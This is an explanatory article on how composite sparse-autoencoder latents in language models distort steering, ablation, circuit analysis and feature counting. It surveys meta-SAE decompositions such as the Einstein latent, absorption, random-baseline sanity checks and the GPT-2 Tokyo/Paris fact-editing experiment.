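# How composite latents distort steering, circuit analysis and the counting of features

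## What a latent is, and how one latent can combine several concepts

Sparse autoencoders are tools for finding out what a neural network represents internally. Researchers apply them mostly to language models, the networks behind chatbots, to describe what a model has detected in a text, change how it behaves, or trace how it reaches an answer. Each use relies on a learned dictionary of units called latents. People usually interpret a latent as one concept, but some latents encode a combination of concepts. A conclusion that overlooks this can be wrong even when the latent looks easy to understand.

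### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still often study, the list has 768 numbers, so an activation is a vector in 768-dimensional space.

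Much of the field assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. A "concept" here is a property that the model represents or uses, such as "red" or "French", whether or not any tool has found it. If a text is about something red and square, its activation includes the sum of a component along a direction v_red and another along v_square. Models appear to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular and must overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition, and it is the usual explanation for why single neurons are hard to interpret.

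A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, slightly simplified, it has two steps:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which computes one number for each latent from the activation x and uses the ReLU function to set negative numbers to zero. A latent is active when its number is above zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's number by that latent's own direction (one column of W_dec) and sums the results into a reconstruction, x̂. A latent's encoder weights and bias determine when it is active, while its decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction, and the two need not match.

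Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the latents' activations)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. SAEs of this kind keep every decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and stretching the directions to compensate. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents instead. The SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small had between 768 and 98,304 latents, of which roughly 35 to 44 were active on an average token.

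Neither term in the training objective refers to concepts. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that this objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a particular underlying structure is a separate goal.

A transcoder has the same two parts as an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input instead of rebuilding the activation it receives. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders with the same kind of sparsity penalty so that the transcoders' latents could substitute for the layer's computation.

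### Why the penalty favours combinations

Leask and colleagues show how latents combine using a network that sees objects with one of three colours (red, green, blue) and one of three shapes (circle, square, triangle). For simplicity, suppose the six concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, so that the activation for a red square is v_red + v_square.

A factored dictionary has six latents, one per concept. A red square activates two of them, each at strength 1. The reconstruction is exact and the penalty is 2λ.

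A composite dictionary has nine latents, one per pairing. The latent for red squares has the decoder direction (v_red + v_square)/√2, where dividing by √2 keeps the length at 1. With an activation of √2 (about 1.41), this latent alone also reproduces the red square exactly, and the penalty is 1.41λ. The composite dictionary is as accurate as the factored one, and its sparsity penalty is 29 per cent lower. In a design that counts active latents, the reduction is larger, from two latents to one.

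A composite latent needs less total activation because the diagonal is shorter than the two sides combined. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives the general argument. Whenever a data point activates two latents with different directions, a third latent pointing straight at the data point could fit it equally well with less total activation. If latents are plentiful, the dictionary with the least total activation has a separate latent for every distinct direction in the data. Enlarging a dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee that its latents will correspond to the six concepts.

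The number of latents required limits this. Factored dictionaries grow with the sum of the options and composite ones with the product, so a hundred colours and a hundred shapes would need 200 factored latents or 10,000 composite ones. A dictionary of limited size has room for only some of the pairings.

Anders, Neo and colleagues observed this preference for combinations in very small networks trained on pairs of concepts (*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, 2024). The concepts do not have to be correlated. *Broken Latents*, a later set of toy experiments, describes an SAE with eight latents trained on four concepts, each present independently in 20 per cent of samples. Two of the concepts occurred together in about 4 per cent of samples, yet the SAE still used a spare latent to represent that combination. It also had a separate latent for each of the two concepts,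 but these were inactive whenever the combined latent was active.

At the other extreme, some concepts never appear apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, notes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate such concepts without further assumptions. Red squares are an easier case. Red circles and blue squares also occur, so the data contain the information needed to tell colour from shape, but the penalty does not reward using it.

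The argument so far concerns which dictionary has the lowest loss, but training may not find that dictionary. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this on synthetic data with 256 known concepts packed into 64 dimensions. Some of the concepts were nested, meaning that one appeared only when another did. In theory, the best dictionary for a single nested pair contains a latent for the joint direction. Across 200 trained SAEs, Plascencia found no such merged latent, and no SAE recovered all the concepts either. A typical concept's closest latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with it (1 would mean the same direction), although reconstruction was nearly perfect. A further 3,300 fits with a faster training method gave the same result. The setting was harsh, with a basic SAE design, about eight concepts present at once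 in the un-nested data and a strict definition of a merge. Still, the result means that the loss argument shows only which way training is pushed, and the number of composite latents in a given SAE has to be measured.

### The two sides of a composite latent

The encoder of the red-square latent is harder to specify than the decoder, because the latent must stay inactive on inputs that are only red or only square. A red circle also has a component of size 0.71 along (v_red + v_square)/√2, because it is red. If the latent responded in proportion to that component, it would add some "square" to the reconstruction of the circle. The bias prevents this. If the encoder weights are twice the decoder direction and the bias is −√2, the four relevant cases come out as follows.

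| Object | Component along the decoder direction | Latent's activation | What the latent writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1.41 | 1.41 | v_red + v_square |
| Red circle | 0.71 | 0 | nothing |
| Blue square | 0.71 | 0 | nothing |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | nothing |

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. In these terms, the encoder draws a flat boundary through activation space, with the red squares on one side and everything else on the other. The encoder therefore acts as a logical "and" of red and square, while the decoder writes the sum of their two directions.

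The failures in steering, circuit analysis, counting and search all follow from these two facts. Adding the decoder direction to a model's activations to increase "red" also adds exactly as much "square". The latent never gives a false alarm when used as a detector of red, but it misses two-thirds of red objects if the three shapes are equally common.

The numbers above apply when colour and shape are always present at equal strength. When their strengths vary separately, a single latent can only scale both together. For an object with red at strength 1 and square at 0.5, its closest reconstruction is 0.75 of each, which leaves a squared error of 0.125. Training a real SAE balances that error against the lower sparsity penalty from using one latent, and a second latent may fire weakly as a correction.

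### Polysemantic latents, splitting and absorption

A polysemantic latent fires on several unrelated things. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) gives the example of a latent in GPT-2 large that fired on the word "too" in the sense of both "excessively" and "also". Such a latent works like an "or", because either sense activates it, and its examples fall into groups. A composite latent works like an "and", so its examples all look alike. Levinson's example is a latent for Einstein whose direction breaks down into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Levinson treats both kinds as failures of atomicity, but the composite kind is harder to notice because its examples don't fall into separate groups. How unrelated the groups are also depends on the observer's vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata's 2026 argument that seemingly polysemantic neurons often detect one coherent pattern,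 and a 2025 argument by Hewitt and colleagues that machines hold concepts for which people have no word.

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent. Leask and colleagues describe a case from 2023 in which a smaller SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger SAE had separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Splitting can also combine concepts, as when "red" splits into "red circle", "red square" and "red triangle", each of which combines the color with a shape.

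Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on an input where a more specific latent already carries its concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *A is for Absorption* after studying SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One latent appeared to detect words that start with S, and did so fairly well, but it did not fire on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction included a component of "starts with S".

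The paper's proof that absorption lowers the loss uses a general concept and a specific one that never occurs without it. If each concept has its own clean latent, the two activations total 2 whenever both concepts occur, and the loss penalizes that total. If the specific latent's direction also includes the general concept, the general latent can switch off in those cases, which reduces the total to 1 and keeps the reconstruction exact. In the paper's toy experiment, the general concept was present in 25 per cent of samples and the specific one in 5 per cent, so by this calculation absorption lowers the average total from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof lets the specific latent's direction grow longer than 1. With the usual length constraint, the average falls only to 0.27, so absorption still lowers the loss, but by less.

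Dorrell uses a different argument to reach a stronger conclusion, that an optimal dictionary has no nested latents, meaning latents that are active only when another latent is. A check of about 3,700 latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small found no pair that violated this condition on the SAE's training text. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal, but the result fits the idea that training removes nested latents. Absorption is one way of removing them, and it produces a latent that is composite only in its decoder. For example, the encoder of a latent for "short" needs to recognise only that word, because the word always starts with "s".

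### Interpretable and still composite

Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the passages that activate it most, or by having a language model read them and propose a description. For the red-square latent, every passage would feature a red square, and the description "red square" would be correct and predict the latent's activity perfectly. But it would be a mistake to then file the latent under "red", or to infer that the model itself uses "red square" as a unit.

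A high automated score is weak evidence that a latent represents a single concept. Levinson scored latents from −1 to 1 by how well a second language model could use a latent's description to tell real activating passages from altered ones. The latent that mixed both senses of "too" scored 0.73, far above its SAE's average of 0.23. In another SAE, trained to keep its latents more distinct, each sense had its own latent, and these scored 0.68 and 0.17. If a latent that mixes unrelated senses can score this well, a composite latent should too, since its examples share all of its concepts.

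The latent would fire on the same passages whether it is a by-product of the penalty or reflects a conjunction that the model computes, so researchers also cannot distinguish these cases by reading the passages. The latent's decoder direction is more informative. If it breaks down into a few directions that recur across the dictionary, the latent is probably composite. Researchers look for such a breakdown by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first.

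## Testing whether a language model's latents are composite

In the coloured-shapes example, a researcher knows the six concepts in advance and can check each latent against them. There is no such list for a language model. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) introduced the meta-SAE to test latents without one. Leask and colleagues, largely the same group, described the method more formally a year later.

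### How a meta-SAE works

Leask and colleagues started from an SAE for GPT-2 small with 49,152 latents. Each latent has a decoder direction of 768 numbers, so the dictionary itself supplies a data set of 49,152 vectors. Their meta-SAE learned to rebuild those vectors with 2,304 latents of its own, called meta-latents, of which about four were active for each vector. Leaving out a constant term, it approximates a latent's decoder direction d as

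d ≈ a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + a₃m₃ + a₄m₄

where each m is the direction of an active meta-latent and each a is its strength. The list of active meta-latents, with their strengths, is the latent's decomposition. No text enters this second round of training.

Like the first SAE, the meta-SAE favours sparse solutions, so it could also form composites, but its small size makes this less likely. For example, a meta-SAE with nine meta-latents could copy the directions of the nine composite latents for coloured shapes and reveal nothing. With only six meta-latents, two active at a time, it can rebuild all nine directions exactly by learning the three colours and the three shapes. The red-square direction is then 0.71 of red plus 0.71 of square. In the GPT-2 experiment, there was one meta-latent for every 21 latents, and the average meta-latent was active on about 85 latents.

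Researchers choose the size of the meta-SAE by judgement. Levinson trained a meta-SAE jointly with the main SAE, using a size ratio of one to eleven, and did not test how the ratio affects the result.

### The Einstein latent

The best-known decomposition is of the Einstein latent. Levinson names three of the six parts that Bussmann and colleagues list.

| Meta-latent | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
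| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

Electricity is an odd match for a physicist known for relativity. Bussmann and colleagues point out that relativity and quantum mechanics are rarer concepts, and a dictionary of 2,304 entries has room mainly for parts that many latents share. Electricity may have been the closest physics entry in the dictionary. The capital E is a fact about spelling, but it could still be a real component of the direction, since absorption would put it there in the same way that it makes the latent for "short" carry "starts with S".

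The six parts also leave out much of the Einstein direction. If their directions were perpendicular and of length 1, they would account for only about 37 per cent of its squared length. The remainder might be whatever is unique to Einstein, or it might break down further. Of the six parts, only the letter E might distinguish him from Max Planck, another famous German physicist. The latent is therefore not a logical "and" of its meta-latents in the way that the red-square latent is an "and" of red and square, and the decomposition describes what the latent writes but not when it fires.

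Other decompositions have a similar mix of sensible and strange parts. A latent for the Android operating system has parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, and one for rugby has parts for sport, Ireland and words starting with R. Bussmann and colleagues call their examples "slightly cherry-picked". The most widely used meta-latent, active on 2 per cent of all latents, had no clear meaning.

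A second meta-SAE, trained on eight SAEs of different sizes at once, showed a neater pattern of feature splitting. One latent for the word "talk" had a single active meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger SAE, the latent split into seven, and most of those listed kept that meta-latent and added another that qualified it, such as one for verbs that open a sentence as commands. The set-up may partly explain the neat pattern, because broad latents recur in several of the eight SAEs. Their directions therefore appear more often in the training data and are more likely to get their own meta-latent.

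Leask and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to test the decompositions on a larger sample. The model described each latent from the passages that activate it, and each meta-latent from what its latents have in common. It was then given the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and had to pick that latent's description from five options. On 1,000 random latents it was right 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing, so the decompositions clearly carry information about their latents. But the wrong options came from random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough to pick the right one. For example, knowing that the Einstein latent relates to science would rule out most of the alternatives. A harder test would use similar latents, such as those for Edison and Newton, as the wrong options.

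### What the explained variance means

The meta-SAE explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. It would explain much less if the directions had nothing in common. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 32 active latents could explain about 6 per cent of the variance of random vectors in 512 dimensions, essentially by dividing 32 by 512. The same division gives 0.5 per cent for four meta-latents in 768 dimensions, which is an underestimate because an encoder can choose the units that fit each vector best. The best four out of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5 per cent. The meta-SAE explained far more than that, so the latents of this SAE share a great deal.

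However, latents can have much in common without being composite, because their directions may be crowded into a small part of the space. If random directions filled only 100 of the 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 would explain roughly 30 per cent of the variance, even though no latent was composite. A fair baseline for the 55 per cent would be a meta-SAE trained on random directions with the same overall spread as the real ones.

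Comparisons between SAEs avoid some of this difficulty. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) explain that composites should be visible in the decoder because a merged latent is more similar to each of its parts than the parts are to each other. Two composites that share a part also resemble each other. The directions for red squares and red circles have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while those for red and square have a similarity of 0. Korznikov and colleagues therefore use a meta-SAE to score how composite a dictionary is.

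*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the same idea to an SAE design that trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. With identical settings, the meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the decoder variance for the largest ordinary SAE and 42 per cent for the nested design. For ordinary SAEs, the share rose with dictionary size. This would be expected if larger dictionaries hold more composites, but near-duplicate latents would also raise it.

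### Whether meta-latents are more basic

Many meta-latents closely match latents in an ordinary SAE of similar size. For the Einstein latent, the closest matches in an SAE with 3,072 latents include latents for scientists, prominent figures, Germany and astronomy. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from an ordinary SAE and retrained only the encoder, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in large SAEs are compositions of latents in small ones, which agrees with their results from swapping latents between SAEs of different sizes.

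The same result limits what a meta-SAE can show. If meta-latents are about as basic as the latents of a small SAE, they may be composite too, because the sparsity penalty favours combinations at every SAE size. Bussmann and colleagues accept this, saying that they have not found the "true" atoms. The two methods also often disagree on which latents belong together. Bussmann and colleagues linked latents that shared a meta-latent, and separately linked latents that resembled the same latent in the small SAE. Only about 29 per cent of the links coincided. This suggests that the set of parts is fairly stable, but the breakdown of a particular latent depends on the method.

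A commenter on the 2024 post objected that a small, lossy meta-SAE might succeed even on an ideal dictionary if it could save space by ignoring rare properties. One of the researchers replied that the units of an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing. But the researcher doubted whether such a dictionary is possible or even desirable.

That reply makes the test valid by definition, but a real model may not fit the definition. A model could represent "dog" and "cat" as separate units and still give them similar directions, because the two words have similar consequences for the rest of a sentence. A meta-SAE would then give each an "animal" part. Levinson found signs of this problem when training SAEs with a penalty for latents that can be decomposed. When the penalty was too strong, reconstruction became much worse and the latents did not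 become more independent. Levinson attributes this to forcing apart directions whose similarity reflects real structure in the data. Levinson also accepts that a latent for Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary entry.

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* argues that a basic set of features exists. It predicts that, if so, SAEs of increasing size should recover a growing set of stable features. This held for SAEs trained on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for purposes such as search. But stability doesn't show whether a latent is basic, because a common combination of features could reappear in every SAE for the same reason it appeared in the first.

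### Whether the model uses the parts

Even a perfect decomposition of the decoder leaves open how the model uses what a latent writes. Suppose a later component of the model responds to whatever lies along some direction r in the activation. The red-square latent then contributes

r · (v_red + v_square)/√2 = 0.71 (r · v_red) + 0.71 (r · v_square)

per unit of activation. If r is v_red, the component responds to colour and ignores shape. If r points along the sum, it responds to both together and most strongly to red squares. The latent's decoder direction is the same in both cases. A meta-SAE has only decoder directions as data, so it returns "red plus square" either way.

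Correlations in the text can also create shared directions, regardless of how the model's later computation uses them. Bussmann and colleagues point out that Einstein is always German and always a physicist, so an SAE can activate fewer latents by using one to represent all of these facts together. The decomposition then reflects which facts occur together in the data. To learn which of them the model treats separately, a researcher has to change one, hold the others fixed and see how the output changes. Bussmann and colleagues tried this on a small scale by steering with meta-latents.

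### Comparison with random baselines

The Einstein example is appealing largely because its parts make sense, and two studies give reasons to be careful with that kind of evidence.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia, a family of open research models, with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, latents from the random copies scored about as well on automated interpretability as latents from the trained model. The scores fell to near chance only when each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. Consistent input vectors and the regularities of text were apparently enough to produce latents that a language model could describe. However, latents from the random copies mostly fired on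 one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those from the trained model covered a wider range of tokens in later layers.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE. They froze either the decoder or the encoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The table gives averages over three runs on Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well the single best latent detects a concept such as sentiment, and editing measures whether changing the latents alters one fact about a subject without altering others.

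| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the SAE with the restricted decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but this is true of only some cells in this table. Across all their models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The restricted decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept, about twice the strength of any part in the Einstein decomposition. However, when the limit was tightened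 to 0.95, which reduces that maximum similarity to 0.31, the SAE still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing.

Some of these near-ties may occur because the tests are too imprecise to detect a difference. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the standard suite of SAE tests and found two of its metrics unfit for use and the rest noisier than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their result as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

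Sensible labels are therefore weaker evidence for meta-SAEs than they seem. A decomposition gives about four descriptions per latent, each broad enough to cover dozens of latents, and a reader who knows the answer is "Einstein" can find a reason why nearly all of them fit. Neither study applied its baselines to a meta-SAE. The natural control would be to train one on the SAE of a randomised model and repeat the five-option test. A score near 73 per cent would mean that the labels reflect regularities in text and provide little evidence of what GPT-2 learned.

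## What happens when a composite latent is used for steering

Steering changes an activation and lets the rest of the model run on the changed activation. Researchers use it to test what a latent does and to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. In both uses, steering with a composite latent may change more than the researcher intended.

### Adding the direction

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, give the usual rule. At every token, the researcher replaces the activation x with

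x′ = x + αd

where d is the latent's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the steering strength. Suppose someone has labelled a latent "red", but its direction is really

d = 0.8 v_red + 0.6 v_square

with v_red and v_square perpendicular. Raising red by 4 requires α = 5, which adds 4 v_red + 3 v_square. A gentler push that raises red by 1 adds 0.75 of square. The ratio of unwanted to wanted change is 0.6/0.8 at every strength, because α multiplies both parts equally. A negative α lowers both in the same proportion.

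Clamping a latent has the same problem, because moving its activation from f to a chosen value t adds (t − f)d, which lies along the same line. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that multiplying the activation by a factor changes nothing where the latent is inactive. Doubling a "red square" latent therefore makes red squares redder and squarer but leaves red circles unchanged, while adding its direction at every token also pushes the circles towards square.

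Steering changes the activation in a fixed ratio, but the visible effect can vary with strength because later layers do not respond in proportion to what they receive. If a model mentioned squares only when the square component exceeded 2, then α = 2.5 would add 2 of red and 1.5 of square, and the output might mention only red. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen saw a change of this general kind in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They steered with a latent that fires on passages where the model disclaims being human. Without steering, disclaimers appeared in 87.5 per cent of answers to questions about the model's identity. At a strength of 500, about a third of the typical length of the activation, a contemplative, philosophical voice replaced the disclaimer, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At 1,000, the disclaimers were gone. The experiment did not establish that the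 latent was composite, but it does show that strength can determine which effect a researcher sees. Seeing only one effect at a single strength is therefore weak evidence that a direction is not composite.

### Removing a latent

Removal seems simpler than addition, but it goes wrong in two ways at once. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) writes it as subtracting what the latent contributes:

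x′ = x − f·d

where f is the latent's activation on that input. Take the dictionary with nine composite latents, one for each pairing of colour and shape, and suppose the aim is to delete "red" while keeping every object's shape.

| Object | After zeroing "red square" | After zeroing all three red latents |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | colour and shape both gone | colour and shape both gone |
| Red circle | unchanged | colour and shape both gone |
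| Red triangle | unchanged | colour and shape both gone |
| Blue square | unchanged | unchanged |

Zeroing the red-square latent removes the shape of red squares along with their redness, and it leaves other red objects unchanged because different latents carry their redness. Zeroing all three latents removes the redness of every red object but also its shape, so no choice of latents to zero removes all the redness and keeps the shapes intact.

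A researcher could instead remove the activation's component along d, whether or not the latent is active. With the symmetrical direction (v_red + v_square)/√2, this removes half of the red from a red circle and adds −0.5 of square, which the circle never had. A blue square loses half of its square component and gains −0.5 of red. The edit now reaches every red object, but it also damages objects that are not red.

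Absorption produces the same pair of failures in a real SAE. Chanin and colleagues measured how strongly Gemma 2 2B preferred the correct first letter of a word, as the correct letter's score minus the average score of the other letters. The "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", so zeroing it there has no effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that zeroing the latent for the word "short" lowered the model's preference for S by more than 6, while no other latent's effect exceeded 0.5. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent's direction, zeroing that latent no longer had a significant effect.

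The decoder direction of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active on the word "short" as the main latent usually is on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" concept. A latent that fires strongly can therefore have a large off-target effect even if its decoder direction is only slightly aligned with the off-target concept. This evidence comes from one latent in one SAE, though the intervention is unusually clear.

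This problem cannot be detected from reconstruction alone. In the formal model in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), a dictionary with absorption and one without it make the same total contribution to the activation on every input. But zeroing the general latent removes its concept from every input when there is no absorption, and only from inputs that lack the specific concept when there is.

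### When the unwanted part cancels

Subtracting one composite latent from another can remove what they share. With the symmetrical latents,

d_red square − d_blue square = (v_red + v_square)/√2 − (v_blue + v_square)/√2 = (v_red − v_blue)/√2

The square terms cancel, so adding √2 times this difference turns a blue square into a red square and a blue circle into a red circle.

Subtraction works only if the dictionary contains both latents, and a small dictionary may not. The shared part must also be equally strong in each. If the first latent were 0.8 v_red + 0.6 v_square and the second 0.6 v_blue + 0.8 v_square, plain subtraction would leave −0.2 v_square. Subtracting three times the second from four times the first would cancel the square part, but choosing those weights requires knowing what each latent is made of. Finally, the difference adds red and subtracts blue, so applying it to a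 green circle subtracts blue that isn't there and leaves the green in place.

Researchers often build steering vectors from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. They subtract the activations within each pair and average the differences, which *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes as a way to minimise confounding effects. Averaging reduces the effect of differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but it doesn't remove a difference that always accompanies the intended change.

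The shared parts of real latents cancel less neatly than those of coloured shapes. If differences between latents isolated single concepts, the latents would form parallelograms, with "red square" minus "blue square" equal to "red circle" minus "blue circle". Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for these parallelograms among SAE decoder directions in Gemma 2 2B and at first found "mostly noise". To find out why, they examined the model's own activations in an early layer, where the pairs Austria–Vienna and Switzerland–Bern should have differed by a common "capital of" direction. Word length distorted the parallelogram, since "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names. Filtering out such distractors greatly improved the parallelograms, but the filter relied on knowing which pairs expressed the same relation.

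Removing the component that steering directions share can also remove what makes them work. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, a 2026 study of a speech model, built directions for four emotions by averaging differences in activations. One shared component accounted for more than 60 per cent of their combined squared strength. Removing it completely lowered the cosine similarity between "angry" and "happy" from 0.69 to −0.56, but the rate of angry speech fell to 0.016, below the rate without steering. These directions were not SAE latents, but the same risk applies to any subtraction.

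### The Tokyo and Paris experiment

Bussmann and colleagues (2024) instead edited the parts of a latent. Their task came from *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one fact about a city while leaving the others alone. They used GPT-2 small and the cities Paris, Tokyo and Cairo, whose names, countries, languages, continents and currencies are each a single token.

GPT-2 small is poor at writing out such facts, so Bussmann and colleagues compared log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. Values closer to zero mean more likely words, and a difference of 1 means one word is about 2.7 times as likely as another.

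The SAE had one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. In the first edit, the researchers gave the model prompts about Tokyo, clamped the Tokyo latent to zero and clamped the Paris latent to the value it takes on text about Paris. In the second edit, they used the parts they had found in the two latents with a meta-SAE.

| Meta-latent | Description | Found in |
|---|---|---|
| 281 | References to cities | both |
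| 389 | Names starting with T | Tokyo |
| 572 | References to Japan | Tokyo |
| 756 | Endings with an i and a final o | Tokyo |
| 1512 | The string "-us" | Paris |
| 1728 | French cities and regions | Paris |
| 1809 | Features of Romance-language words, such as accents | Paris |
| 1927 | Capital cities | Paris |

They rebuilt the Tokyo direction without meta-latents 281, 389 and 572, added meta-latent 1809 at the strength it has in the Paris direction, and rescaled the result. The next table gives the log-probabilities of the answers for Tokyo, then for Paris.

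| Answers | No steering | Latents swapped | Meta-latents edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan / France | −11.1 / −16.9 | −19.3 / −10.0 | −12.3 / −13.3 |
| Japanese / French | −9.6 / −16.4 | −14.1 / −9.9 | −12.2 / −10.9 |
| Asia / Europe | −12.4 / −14.8 | −14.6 / −13.3 | −13.1 / −14.4 |
| Yen / Euro | −11.2 / −15.0 | −13.2 / −12.4 | −13.3 / −11.5 |

Swapping the latents changed all four top answers. After the meta-latent edit, the model's top answers for Tokyo were French as the language and the euro as the currency, but still Japan as the country and Asia as the continent.

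Steering changed the top answers only for language and currency, but it also shifted the probabilities for the other facts. Japan began more than 300 times as likely as France and ended less than three times as likely. On a natural log scale, its lead shrank by 4.8, almost as much as the 5.5 shift in the yen's lead over the euro. The top answer changed for currency and not for country partly because Japan started with a larger lead than the yen did.

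Even so, a weaker version of the swap probably could not have produced the same result. If the log-probabilities moved in proportion to the strength of the swap, Japan would be the first answer to flip, at about 38 per cent of full strength, followed by the language at about 62 per cent and the currency at 81 per cent. A partial swap would therefore change the country from Japan well before it changed the currency to the euro. The meta-latent edit produced the opposite pattern, which suggests that it changed the direction of the shift as well as its size.

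Bussmann and colleagues found this edit by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents. If they could keep or remove each of Tokyo's four, and add or leave out each of the four found only in Paris, there were 256 candidates. With that many, one may give a neat result by chance, and they did not check whether the same kind of edit worked on other cities. The search also produced only four of the 15 possible sets of changes to the four attributes: currency alone; currency and language; currency, language and country; and all four. No combination changed the country alone, or the language without the currency.

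Some successful edits are hard to explain. Adding meta-latent 1728, for French cities, made the model place Tokyo in Europe and changed every other attribute, as one might expect. But adding 1512, for the string "-us", in place of 1809 made the model place Tokyo in France while still placing it in Asia. Bussmann and colleagues suggest this happened because few capitals end in "-us", but admit that the explanation is unsatisfactory, especially since the edit had removed the meta-latent for cities. The description of 1512 may be incomplete, in which case the meta-latent is itself a composite.

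It is also odd that Japan remained the top prediction after the edit removed the meta-latent for Japan. Other latents, or the part of the activation that the SAE does not capture, may have supplied the information about the country. The edit was at layer 8 of 12, and later work on GPT-2 small found that facts about a city begin to move from its name to other tokens after layer 7.

The measurements were also narrow. Even the most likely answer in the table had a probability below one in 10,000, so the figures rank a few candidates but do not show what the model would write. The researchers did not check whether the edits harmed the model's performance on anything else. They called the experiment an informal case study, and it used one meta-SAE at one point in one small model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the more formal paper that followed tested the meta-SAE's reconstruction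 of decoder directions but did not test any interventions.

The more recent *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains an SAE on many steering vectors and interprets each resulting direction by steering with it. If steering with a direction made the model place cities in France, the method would describe the direction by that effect, even if the inputs associated with it suggested a spelling pattern.

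### Whether the model keeps the facts apart

If GPT-2 small stored a city's country and continent inseparably, an SAE latent that combined them would be accurate. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether the two can be separated, using 40 cities and four public SAEs. They trained a selector to choose latents that would change the country and preserve the continent, then ran the model on two cities and copied the chosen latents from one to the other. For comparison, they did the same with individual neurons and with directions learned from examples of the desired edit. The table shows results at layer 1.

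| What they copied | Country changed correctly | Continent preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Latents of the best SAE | 95% | 51% |
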